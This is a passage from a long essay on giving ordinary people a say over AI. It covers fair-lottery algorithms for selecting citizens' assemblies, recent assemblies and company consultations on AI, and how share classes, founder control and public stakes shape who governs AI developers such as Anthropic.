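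Graduates and people without degrees can have the same average chance of a seat when everyone who was sent a letter is counted, even if a volunteer without a degree is nine times as likely to get one as a graduate who volunteers. Suppose the organisers sent 10,000 letters to each group and set aside 20 seats for each. One in 100 of the people without degrees volunteered, compared with nine in 100 of the graduates. The average chance per letter is 0.2 per cent in both groups, because the unequal chances among volunteers cancel out the unequal rates of refusal. This weakens a graduate's complaint about her lower chance, but the equality holds only for each group as a whole, and a person who had to refuse still has no chance.

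A panel can also meet its quotas and still be unrepresentative. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, it could have the right number of women and of young people but the wrong number of young women.

### Making the smallest chance as large as possible

With one quota, as in the example, organisers who treat similar volunteers alike cannot choose each person's chance of selection. Real panels have quotas for sex, age, education, region and sometimes political opinion at once, and many lotteries can satisfy them. Older software added people one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each person's chance of selection.

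Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, turned the task into an optimisation problem. Call the number of volunteers *n* and the number of seats *k*. A valid panel is any set of *k* volunteers in which the number of people from each group lies between that group's lower and upper quota. The problem is then:

1. Give each valid panel *P* a probability λ(*P*) of zero or more, so that all the probabilities add up to 1.
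2. Work out each volunteer's chance, *p*(*i*), by adding up λ(*P*) over all the valid panels that include volunteer *i*.
3. Choose the probabilities that make the smallest *p*(*i*) as large as possible.

The volunteers' chances always add up to *k*, so the smallest can never exceed *k*/*n*, which is 4 per cent in the example above.

Organisers can choose between lotteries that meet the same quotas but give volunteers different chances of being picked. Suppose eight people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Three of the volunteers are men with degrees, three are women without degrees, one is a man without a degree and one is a woman with a degree. The last two can serve only with each other, while the other six can form nine valid pairs. A lottery over only those nine pairs would meet every quota but exclude the last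 two volunteers. If the organisers instead give those two a 1/4 probability of being drawn together and share the remaining 3/4 evenly among the nine pairs, all eight volunteers have a 25 per cent chance of a seat.

In practice, quotas rarely allow everyone exactly equal chances of being selected. Leximin, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues put into use, first makes the smallest chance as large as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it then makes the second-smallest chance as large as possible, and so on.

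No computer could list every valid panel in a large pool, but a lottery over a fairly small number of panels can always reach the best result. The program chooses these panels using a method called column generation. It starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most and recalculates, repeating this until no new panel would improve fairness.

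Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels in Europe and North America to compare leximin with Legacy, an earlier method used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. In nine of the ten pools, Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance close to zero. Under leximin, the smallest chance ranged from 26 to 65 per cent of what a simple draw would give, with a median of 49 per cent. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so a simple draw would have given everyone a 6.4 per cent chance. Legacy gave at least one of them a chance of at most 0.03 per cent, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under leximin.

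### A more random draw

Leximin protects the people with the smallest chances but puts no limit on the largest, which gives volunteers a reason to lie. In the example with 1,000 volunteers, a graduate who said she had no degree would raise her chance from 2.2 to nearly 20 per cent. When quotas overlap, a liar can gain much more by claiming a rare combination of features. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that trying to reduce this incentive only by holding down the largest chances often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Organisers could ask for proof of age or education, but volunteers can rarely prove their political opinions.

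Another weakness is the use of so few panels. Four pairs are enough to give each of the eight volunteers a 25 per cent chance, but each man with a degree could then serve with only one particular woman. To avoid such patterns, *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes maximising entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. If quotas are the only constraint, this gives every valid panel the same probability, so each of the ten pairs would have a 10 per cent chance. The draw would be more random, but individuals' chances would be less equal, with six volunteers having a 30 per cent chance of serving and the other two only 10 per cent.

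Organisers could explain this method to the public in a sentence: draw 40 names, check the quotas, and start again if the panel fails. That would take far too long in practice, so the algorithm counts valid panels instead. It goes through the volunteers in order and keeps a tally, *z*, of how many people from each group it has already included. If *w*(*i*) records the groups to which volunteer *i* belongs, the number of ways to complete the panel is

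φ(*i*, *z*) = φ(*i* + 1, *z* + *w*(*i*)) + φ(*i* + 1, *z*).

The first term is the number of panels that include her, and the second is the number that leave her out. The program uses these counts to calculate how likely she should be to get a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz add several shortcuts because the program would be too slow to use without them.

Their program could draw panels in 78 of 86 real cases. In 47 cases where they could compare methods, they measured inequality in volunteers' chances with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everybody has the same chance. The coefficient averaged 0.44 for leximin, 0.48 for the new method and 0.51 for Legacy. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no method resists lying better than the new one. A second version lets organisers set individual chances first, for example at leximin's values, and then makes the draw as random as those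 chances allow. This version is slower and, with leximin's values, finished in 48 of the 86 cases.

If the draw is unpredictable, a company can't know whom to try to influence until the names are known. Organisers can let the public watch the draw by publishing a numbered list of possible panels and picking a number with a lottery machine. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels generated by the new method, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that nobody's chance of selection is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. That guarantee is loose if the intended chance is 4 per cent, because the actual chance could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5 per cent.

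### Filling empty chairs

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence from 22 assemblies in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. People with little money find it harder to deal with a sick child or a last-minute shift at work. Dropout can therefore undo some of what the quotas achieved.

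Organisers often keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some draw a complete second panel in the same way as the first. Suppose a panel of 40 has ten members under 30, who each have a 30 per cent chance of dropping out, and 30 older members, who each have a 10 per cent chance. On average, three members of each group will leave. If organisers choose eight alternates in the same proportions as the panel, two will be young and six older. They will usually have too few young alternates and will have paid several older ones who aren't needed.

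Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving. They then simulate many sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who best restore the quotas across the simulations. On real data, this kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates. Errors in the estimates do much less harm when the method minimizes the panel's distance from its quotas than when it counts any missed quota as total failure.

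When people refused or were unavailable, the Swiss organisers drew replacements from the other volunteers. The final size of the Snohomish County assembly is unclear. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 members, while KNKX, whose reporter attended, counted 29. If 11 people left, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members.

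### What assemblies on AI have done

The newest assembly covers AI only as part of a wider subject, the move to digital technology. The Brussels region planned to bring together about 65 residents in autumn 2026 to discuss how it can make this move sustainable, fair and accessible (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The residents will send recommendations to the regional government.

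Snohomish County's assembly met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise on how the county government should use AI, if at all. The idea came from reports that local officials were using ChatGPT to write emails and speeches. Members learned that the county already used AI in several ways, including a tool that suggests questions for emergency call handlers to ask. Some wondered aloud why they had been invited if officials had already decided.

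The assembly's recommendations needed 80 per cent support, and 35 passed. Members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to have humans make all final decisions, and to set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and employees. A proposal that the county not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote, and a different assembly drawn from the same volunteers could easily have passed it.

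The assembly had no power to adopt its own proposals. The county council had agreed beforehand to receive them and respond, and The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* said the council was expected to explain which ones it would carry out and why. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) reported that councillors would try to turn the recommendations into law. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July. A promise to respond is weaker than a vote, but it makes the report harder for councillors to ignore quietly.

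The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had still less formal power, because the university centre that organised it had no authority over AI policy. Its 40 members wrote 20 proposals for politicians and the wider public, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and long-term funding for research. The funding would suit a research centre like the organiser, but members could have favoured it without being steered, since people in the region already trusted researchers. In the survey before the meetings, 57 per cent expressed high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

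In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected members of the Belgian public met in Brussels. Democracy Technologies (2024) reports that the aim was to help shape a European vision for AI. The European Parliament was weeks away from its final debate on the AI Act, but the assembly was not there to debate any particular law.

More assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent one in Britain, made by a meeting of stakeholders rather than by people chosen by lot. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants international talks on AI to include citizen deliberation. Ireland's record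 is the most encouraging, because assemblies there led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, though the whole electorate approved each constitutional change in a referendum.

### Consultations by AI companies

Frontier developers have consulted many more people than any of these assemblies did, but they did not give a randomly chosen group a decision to make. Landemore lists the main examples in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about how they used AI and what they hoped for. In 2023 it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on these principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution,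 with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2022, Meta ran a forum on harassment in virtual reality, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in small online discussions. It ran two more forums in 2023 and 2024, both on generative AI and each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Because participants discussed the issues with each other, Meta's forums were closer to an assembly than a questionnaire is. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which usually polls people after they have discussed a subject, helped to run the first forum. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that Stanford's polls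 are little more than an interactive survey, because participants do not write proposals together.

Unlike an assembly, a consultation can reach people who could never spare four days. The translator could answer an AI interviewer between jobs. But the company would choose the questions, summarise everyone's answers, and decide what to do about them.

### Proposals for binding power

Kevin Frazier, the law professor who called Anthropic's trust a gamble on its members' character, has proposed a more powerful body. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a council of 100 Americans chosen at random, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. The US government would then buy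 only models that follow one of the three. A developer could refuse and give up federal contracts, so the council's power would depend on how much developers wanted those contracts. Frazier expects private customers to prefer the same models. If they do, the council's choices could affect the translator, who would have no chance of joining it.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", whose members would be chosen by lot to decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a company may use people's data and on what conditions. One possible use is the training of generative AI, where asking each person is impractical and data about one person often reveals something about others. The paper presents this as a design for the future and does not test it. Individuals would lose some control over their data, since an assembly could consent to the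 use of the translator's translations in a training set even if she wanted to keep them out.

The most ambitious plan is a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, compare the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after the hare if he expects the others to give up. Companies and governments might likewise slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang think that inspectors hired by the companies cannot provide that trust, but that an assembly independent of companies and governments could. However, the Chinese government would have to let members drawn in China criticise its policy.

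Putting people chosen by lot on developers' boards seems a poor use of the method, because one or two directors cannot resemble a population and the other directors could outvote them. If people chosen by lot held a third of the seats on a technical panel such as the EU's, they would spend most of their time listening to the scientists on matters they were not there to judge. They are better suited to a separate panel with a narrow question to answer.

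Even a separate panel can misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose a panel of 40 could veto the release of a model, and 55 per cent of the public would approve the release after hearing the same evidence. If organisers drew the panel purely at random, about one panel in five would have a majority against release. With 400 members, the figure would be about one in 50, but a panel that size would be expensive and would have to do most of its work in small groups.

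### Expertise, briefings, secrets and speed

Snohomish County's assembly included people who worked with AI and people who had never heard of a large language model. A panel like that could not find out why a model had helped someone attack a hospital's computers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes leaving such diagnosis to specialists and having assemblies consider how much risk society should accept and, afterwards, whether institutions had acted legitimately. Members of Frazier's council would be similarly limited, choosing among constitutions but not writing them.

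There is some evidence that lay members ask useful questions. Al Hleileh, who runs a company that helps governments buy technology, spoke to the Snohomish assembly. He told Mehr Demokratie that members wanted to know what happens to their data when someone buys the supplier, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a permit decision. Officials in his field usually asked him about purchasing timetables and technical standards.

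Members who know little at the start depend on the people who brief them. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the council's training materials, so developers would help teach the people choosing their rules. Snohomish County's executive instead kept county staff out of the assembly to protect its independence. Members therefore could not question the staff whose work they were writing rules for, which one of the assembly's sponsors on the county council thought was a mistake. Facilitators can also influence the result. One member complained that they kept turning the discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the facilitators eventually agreed to attach as an appendix.

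The American grand jury is a warning about panels that hear from only one side. Its members come from a random pool of citizens, and federal prosecutors generally need their approval to charge someone with a serious crime. But they normally hear only the prosecutor's side. US Justice Department figures show that grand juries refused to indict in 11 of about 162,000 federal cases in 2010. Prosecutors drop many weak cases before that stage, so the figures do not prove that jurors approve whatever they see. Still, an AI oversight panel that heard only from a developer's staff might veto releases about as rarely as grand juries refuse to indict.

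Trial juries hear from both sides, and an AI panel could do the same. A developer could present its case for releasing a model, and independent testers with their own budget could argue against it. Panel members could call more witnesses. Organisers can also open the process to outside scrutiny. In Snohomish County, they promised public access to meetings and materials and arranged an independent evaluation.

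A panel could not meet in public if its evidence included instructions for making a virus or details that would help a thief copy a model. People chosen at random already work in secret on grand juries, where jurors who reveal what they heard risk punishment for contempt of court. Most decisions about acceptable risk don't require the most dangerous details. A panel could hear that testers put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 without learning how to cause one. But somebody has to write that summary, and the public could not check whether it was fair, so secrecy makes the problem of one-sided briefings worse.

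Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. Recruiting and briefing a new assembly for each model would take months, and a company might have to decide within hours whether to withdraw a dangerous one. The forum essay suggests that an assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. Frazier's standing council could also meet again if new models made its constitutions inadequate. In his plan, though, a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would decide when to reconvene the council, and therefore when the public has a say.

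Serving on a standing panel is also a much bigger commitment. Only 177 of 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland volunteered for four days of meetings, and fewer would probably agree to be on call for two years. Good pay would help employees, as would a legal right to return to their jobs, which many countries give jurors. The translator would need more than that, because no law can make her clients wait until she returns.

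## Does owning shares in AI companies give ordinary people a say in running them?

Most shares in an AI company give their holders no control over it, though buying shares is in principle the most open way into one. When a company lists on a stock exchange, almost anyone with a brokerage account and the price of one share can become a part-owner. The translator in Lisbon could do this much more easily than she could serve two years on a panel, because she would need no invitation, degree, visa or interview.

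A share normally entitles its owner to a portion of any dividends, a portion of the price if somebody buys the company, and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, whose staff write the model's rules, including what it refuses to do. Shareholders don't vote on those rules themselves. Each share usually has one vote for each seat, so a group with 51 per cent of the votes can fill every seat up for election, leaving none for the other 49 per cent.

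Companies with multi-class shares give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder keeps ten, with ten votes each, and the public buys the other 90, with one vote each. The founder is entitled to only 10 per cent of the profits but has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 per cent, so the public shareholders cannot outvote her even if they all vote together.

### Anthropic's single share

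Anthropic separated the two rights further when it listed in November 2026. Its prospectus sets out five classes of share, two of which have only one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Right to money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
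| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which decides three of the seven directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The public could buy only Class A shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any listing has raised. The banks then used an option to sell more, and Anthropic (2026) announced a final total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Buyers in the listing still got less than 7 per cent of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all.

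If every Class A holder except the founders voted to replace Dario Amodei as a director, the founders could outvote them with their single Class F share alone. The other holders would have less than 49.9 per cent of the vote, because the founders own Class A shares too. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally could not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Selling more shares would not change this, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the votes however many Class A shares exist (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In the imaginary company with 100 shares, by contrast, issuing another 20 to the public would leave the founder with 100 votes out of 210, so she would lose her majority. When Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally turn into Class A shares with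 votes, but the votes come out of the public's 49.9 per cent.

The founders' voting power therefore depends very little on how much of the company they own. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put Dario Amodei's stake in August at about 2 per cent. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to the prospectus, and has promised to give away 80 per cent of them. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would together own about 34 million shares, or 0.2 per cent of the company, and would still cast 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

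Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can direct that vote because the founders' company acts by majority. Nobody can apply to join that company. Wise points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, though he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder. Large investors also lost influence. Before the listing, according to loops, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors by themselves, but the founders now fill that seat through their share.

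Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The software company Palantir has a similar class, though it gives the founders just under half of the votes rather than just over half. People who bought shares in the listing also knew the terms. The investors' consent makes it hard for them to claim they were cheated, but the translator did not consent to these terms by using Claude.

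### When the public's votes would count

While the founders' share exists, Class A holders could decide an election only if a majority of the founders cannot agree. The votes of the Class F share then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so for that decision Anthropic would work like a company with one vote per share. Suppose the founders are deadlocked over a candidate and Class A holders support her by 60 per cent to 40. She would receive 29.9 per cent of the total vote from Class A and 30.1 per cent from the Class F share, and win with 60 per cent.

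The founders may never tie, because at least four of the seven will agree on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains. A tie is more likely after one founder has left, because six can split evenly. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than the public bought in the listing. Unless the rule excludes those shares, the founders would help set the proportions that are supposed to settle their own disagreement.

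The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Founders can lose their place if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed by the others for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus. That draft also counted successors towards the minimum of three. If they still count, the arrangement could outlast most of the founders.

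Even after that, the public would elect only three directors. The trust would still choose the other four, and its own share has no expiry date.

Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, also gives each class of shares a separate vote on some changes that would harm its rights. Class A holders might use this vote to block a change to their shares, but it would not help them choose a chief executive or change a rule about what Claude refuses to do.

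### Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin

Founders at other AI developers keep control in a more familiar way, by holding most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, although he owns less than 15 per cent of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Alphabet in the same way, while some other shareholders own a class of shares with no votes. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Elon Musk kept a majority of its votes.

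Outside shareholders at Meta have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. These proposals have at times won most of the votes from shareholders other than Zuckerberg and his colleagues, but they failed each time because Zuckerberg voted against them.

Anthropic spreads this power over seven people, while the others give it to one or two. But it also protects its founders' control better, because they can give away nearly all their wealth before losing it. When Zuckerberg, Page or Brin sells a ten-vote share, it normally becomes a one-vote share, so a founder of those companies who gives away most of his fortune eventually loses control.

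OpenAI relies on a foundation for control instead of founders' shares. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing at a value of up to $1 trillion, and might file for it in the second half of 2026. Under its present structure, a listing would make little difference to a small investor's influence, because only the foundation chooses directors, although others own 74 per cent of the shares. A listing could bring new share classes and rules, as it did at Anthropic, but a company has no obvious reason to give the public more votes than its earlier investors had.

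### Does founder control protect a mission?

Investors buy these shares anyway. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has long tracked American listings. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, as did 41 per cent of all companies that listed that year. Over the previous four and a half decades, about 10 per cent of all newly listed companies did.

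Ritter also found that multi-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. The companies' prospects might explain both the votes and the returns, because a founder whose company has excellent prospects can demand extra votes, while one who struggles to find buyers has to accept one vote per share. The gap therefore may not show that founders do better when shareholders cannot interfere. Three years is also a short time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that multi-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but lose the advantage within about a decade.

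None of this research measures whether a company treats its users well. Anthropic defended the founders' share by telling investors that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It also told them that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, and it can point to some decisions of that kind. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking. It also reports that Anthropic chose not to build image and video generators, though it thought they would sell, to spend its computing power on research and safety instead.

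The danger it describes is realistic. If Anthropic had one vote per share and no trust, an investor who thought its safety work wasteful could buy a large stake, persuade other shareholders to elect new directors, cut the safety work, and sell once higher profits had raised the share price, without having to live with the later consequences. Neither a wealthy fund nor a crowd of small shareholders can do this while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes.

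The same protection also blocks shareholders who want a company to be more careful. For years, activist investors raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child-safety claims. Zuckerberg's votes had shielded the company from investors whose requests might have been wise even on financial grounds. Users benefit from founder control only when the founders' judgement is good.

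The argument from mission supports keeping control from whoever buys the most shares more strongly than it supports giving control to the founders. A board that users elected would be equally safe from a takeover, and so would the trust, which already chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic would need to show that its founders will protect the mission better than either. Their record is some evidence, but it covers only five years, almost all of them without public shareholders.

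### Who owns the shares and who votes them

If every AI company abolished its special share classes, each share would have one vote, but people would still own very unequal numbers of shares. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and share funds that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. If all these households voted their holdings, the richest tenth could outvote the rest by voting together. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58 per cent of American families owned some shares, but only about one in five owned any directly.

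Companies going public can reserve some shares for small investors, who usually get few because banks prefer to sell to large institutions. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for small investors. If they received the full 20 per cent, they hold about 225 million shares, or 1.3 per cent of the company and roughly 1 per cent of the general vote.

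Someone allocated ten shares at the offering price of $83 was $285 better off on paper when the shares opened on the exchange at $111.50. Someone who bought on the first morning paid the higher price, and by the afternoon the shares had fallen to about $95. The translator might have made or lost money, but either way she would have gained no influence over Claude.

Most people who own shares hold them through a pension or an investment fund, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. A nurse whose pension includes Alphabet shares bears the loss if they fall, but an employee of the fund manager votes on her behalf, and she did not choose that employee. The employee is closer to holding a position of control than she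 is, at least at companies where no founder has a majority of the votes.

BlackRock and Vanguard now let some of their investors pick from a list of voting policies, such as following the company's recommendations or giving more weight to environmental concerns. Few of those eligible have done so. In the United States, small investors who own shares directly vote only about 30 per cent of them, while institutions vote most of theirs. Not voting is reasonable when one person's holding cannot affect the result, but it gives fund managers even more influence than their holdings alone would.

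### A public stake

Politicians have proposed a different way of spreading ownership, in which the government would hold shares for everybody, including people who could never afford to buy any. The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a fund that would hold 50 per cent of major AI companies. It has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. President Trump has also expressed interest in a public stake, and OpenAI has reportedly held talks about a 5 per cent stake for the US government. Neither amounts to an agreement with published terms, and those terms would determine who could vote the shares.

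A public stake in AI companies might give people a lot of money. Suppose the major AI companies were worth $5 trillion together and a fund owned half. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each of about 260 million American adults would receive roughly $385 a year. A 5 per cent stake in a single company worth $1 trillion would give each adult about $8 at the same payout rate. These payments would grow if the companies did. They would address the serious complaint about who profits from AI, but they would not give recipients any more say over the companies' rules.

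Existing public funds mostly don't give citizens a direct vote in the companies they invest in. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, but trustees appointed by the governor manage the investments. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Its managers vote at thousands of company meetings and announce most of their votes a few days beforehand. Norwegians can influence the managers by electing a parliament that sets the fund's general rules, but they can't vote the fund's shares themselves.

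The US government accepted even less influence when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. If it took 5 per cent of OpenAI on similar terms, citizens would not gain a vote or any new positions to compete for. Even on better terms, the government could not use its stake to elect directors as long as OpenAI's foundation appoints all of them.

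Anthropic has already put a stake of about the same size to public use. It placed its 846.8 million Class N shares, the 5 per cent that Lichtenberg mentions, in its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they carry no votes.

If a fund held 50 per cent of a company with one vote per share, it would need only a little support from other shareholders to choose the whole board. Whoever ran the fund would then hold one of the most powerful positions of control over AI, perhaps at several competing companies at once. If the president appointed that person, American voters would have some influence over the developers through presidential elections, though they would also be voting on taxes, wars and other issues. At Anthropic, a fund that held half of the Class A shares would have only 25 per cent of the general vote, and the founders would outvote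 it unless the law that created the fund also cancelled the Class F share.

### Ballots for citizens

The fund could instead pass its votes on to citizens, so that every adult would help choose the directors of AI companies. This comes much closer to Kolodny's Equal Influence than a dividend does, because each citizen would have the same opportunity to affect who runs the companies, without having to buy shares.

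Its effect depends on what happens to the votes of people who do not take part. Suppose the fund has 50 of a company's 100 votes and private investors cast the other 50. Thirty per cent of citizens return a ballot, and they favour a candidate by 60 per cent to 40.

| Rule | The fund's votes for and against her | Private votes she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fund casts only the votes of citizens who took part | 9 and 6 | 24 of 50 |
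| The fund casts all its votes in the same proportions as the ballots | 30 and 20 | 21 of 50 |
| The fund casts all its votes for the citizens' favourite | 50 and 0 | 1 of 50 |

Under the first two rules, private investors largely decide the election, although the public owns half of the company. The third rule gives citizens real power, but it also lets 18 per cent of adults (60 per cent of the 30 per cent who voted) direct the votes of everybody's shares. A minority can also decide elections for public office when turnout is low, and few people think this makes those elections worthless. But voters in those elections have parties and news reports to help them. Most citizens would know nothing about the candidates for an AI company's board, and the company would have a strong incentive to tell them whom to support.

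Citizens would also need candidates other than the company's own nominees. Many large American companies let shareholders put candidates on the company's ballot only if they have owned 3 per cent of the shares for three years. At Anthropic's offer price, 3 per cent of the company would cost about $42 billion. If a law gave citizens ballots but left nominations to the existing directors, citizens could choose only among people those directors had already approved. To give citizens a way to become directors, the law would also have to let them nominate candidates, for example by collecting a certain number of signatures.

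And the fund's voters would be Americans. The translator would have to hope that they cared how the system treats people in Portugal.

### One vote for each holder

Companies can also give each shareholder one vote instead of one vote per share. The 1791 charter of the first Bank of the United States partly did this by giving larger shareholders fewer votes per share and allowing nobody more than 30 votes.

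If each shareholder had one vote, a rich shareholder could gain more by spreading his shares among friends or companies he controls. A softer rule, which gives each holder votes equal to the square root of the number of shares, has the same problem. Someone with a million shares would have 1,000 votes. If he divided them equally among 100 accounts, each account would have 100 votes, and he would have 10,000. Companies would need to check who controlled each account. This is possible, since brokers already verify their customers' identities, but the law would also have to decide whether a pension fund with a million members counts as one holder or a million.

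At Anthropic, a rule of one vote per holder would not weaken the founders' control if it applied only within Class A, because the founders' share would still outvote the whole class. If it applied to the entire company, the seven founders would have seven votes among perhaps millions. Investors who put in billions would have no more votes than someone with a single share, and they would probably refuse to invest on those terms. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power could not easily do without their money.

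Tying votes to shares also raises a moral problem, because people have to pay to vote. Ninety-five dollars is not much for a chief executive, or probably for the translator, but it is several weeks' income for many people whose schools or hospitals use these systems. Democracies once required voters to own property and gave that up for good reasons. Giving each shareholder one vote, regardless of how many shares they own, would be more equal but would still exclude most of the people the company's decisions affect.

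### A seat for small investors

A smaller reform would reserve a board seat for a director chosen by minority shareholders. One way to do this is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. To be certain of winning *k* of *n* seats, a group needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes. Three of Anthropic's seats depend on the general vote. If all three came up together, a group would need more than 25 per cent of the votes to be certain of one seat and more than 50 per cent to be certain of two. The outside holders of Class A shares could probably win one seat, but never two.

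The large funds, however, would choose that director, because small investors have only about 1 per cent of the vote. Italy's experience is similar. Its law reserves at least one board seat at each listed company for a candidate from a minority list, but shareholders need a minimum stake to propose a list, and fund managers propose many of the lists that win seats.

A company could avoid this by letting only small investors vote for the seat, giving each of them one vote and the right to run. The seat would be the first elected position of control at a frontier developer that someone without money or contacts had a fair chance of winning. The director would see the board's papers, could question the chief executive about a release, and could make the other directors explain their decisions, but the other six could outvote her every time. She would legally owe her duty to the company as a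 whole, not to the people who elected her, so she could not promise to vote as they wished or tell them what she had learned in confidence.

The people who elected her would also be voting primarily as investors. If the translator owned one Anthropic share and Anthropic doubled the price of the system she works with, the rise in her share's value might pay for a few days' use. The translator has far more at stake as a user than as an owner, but a seat for small investors represents her only as an owner.

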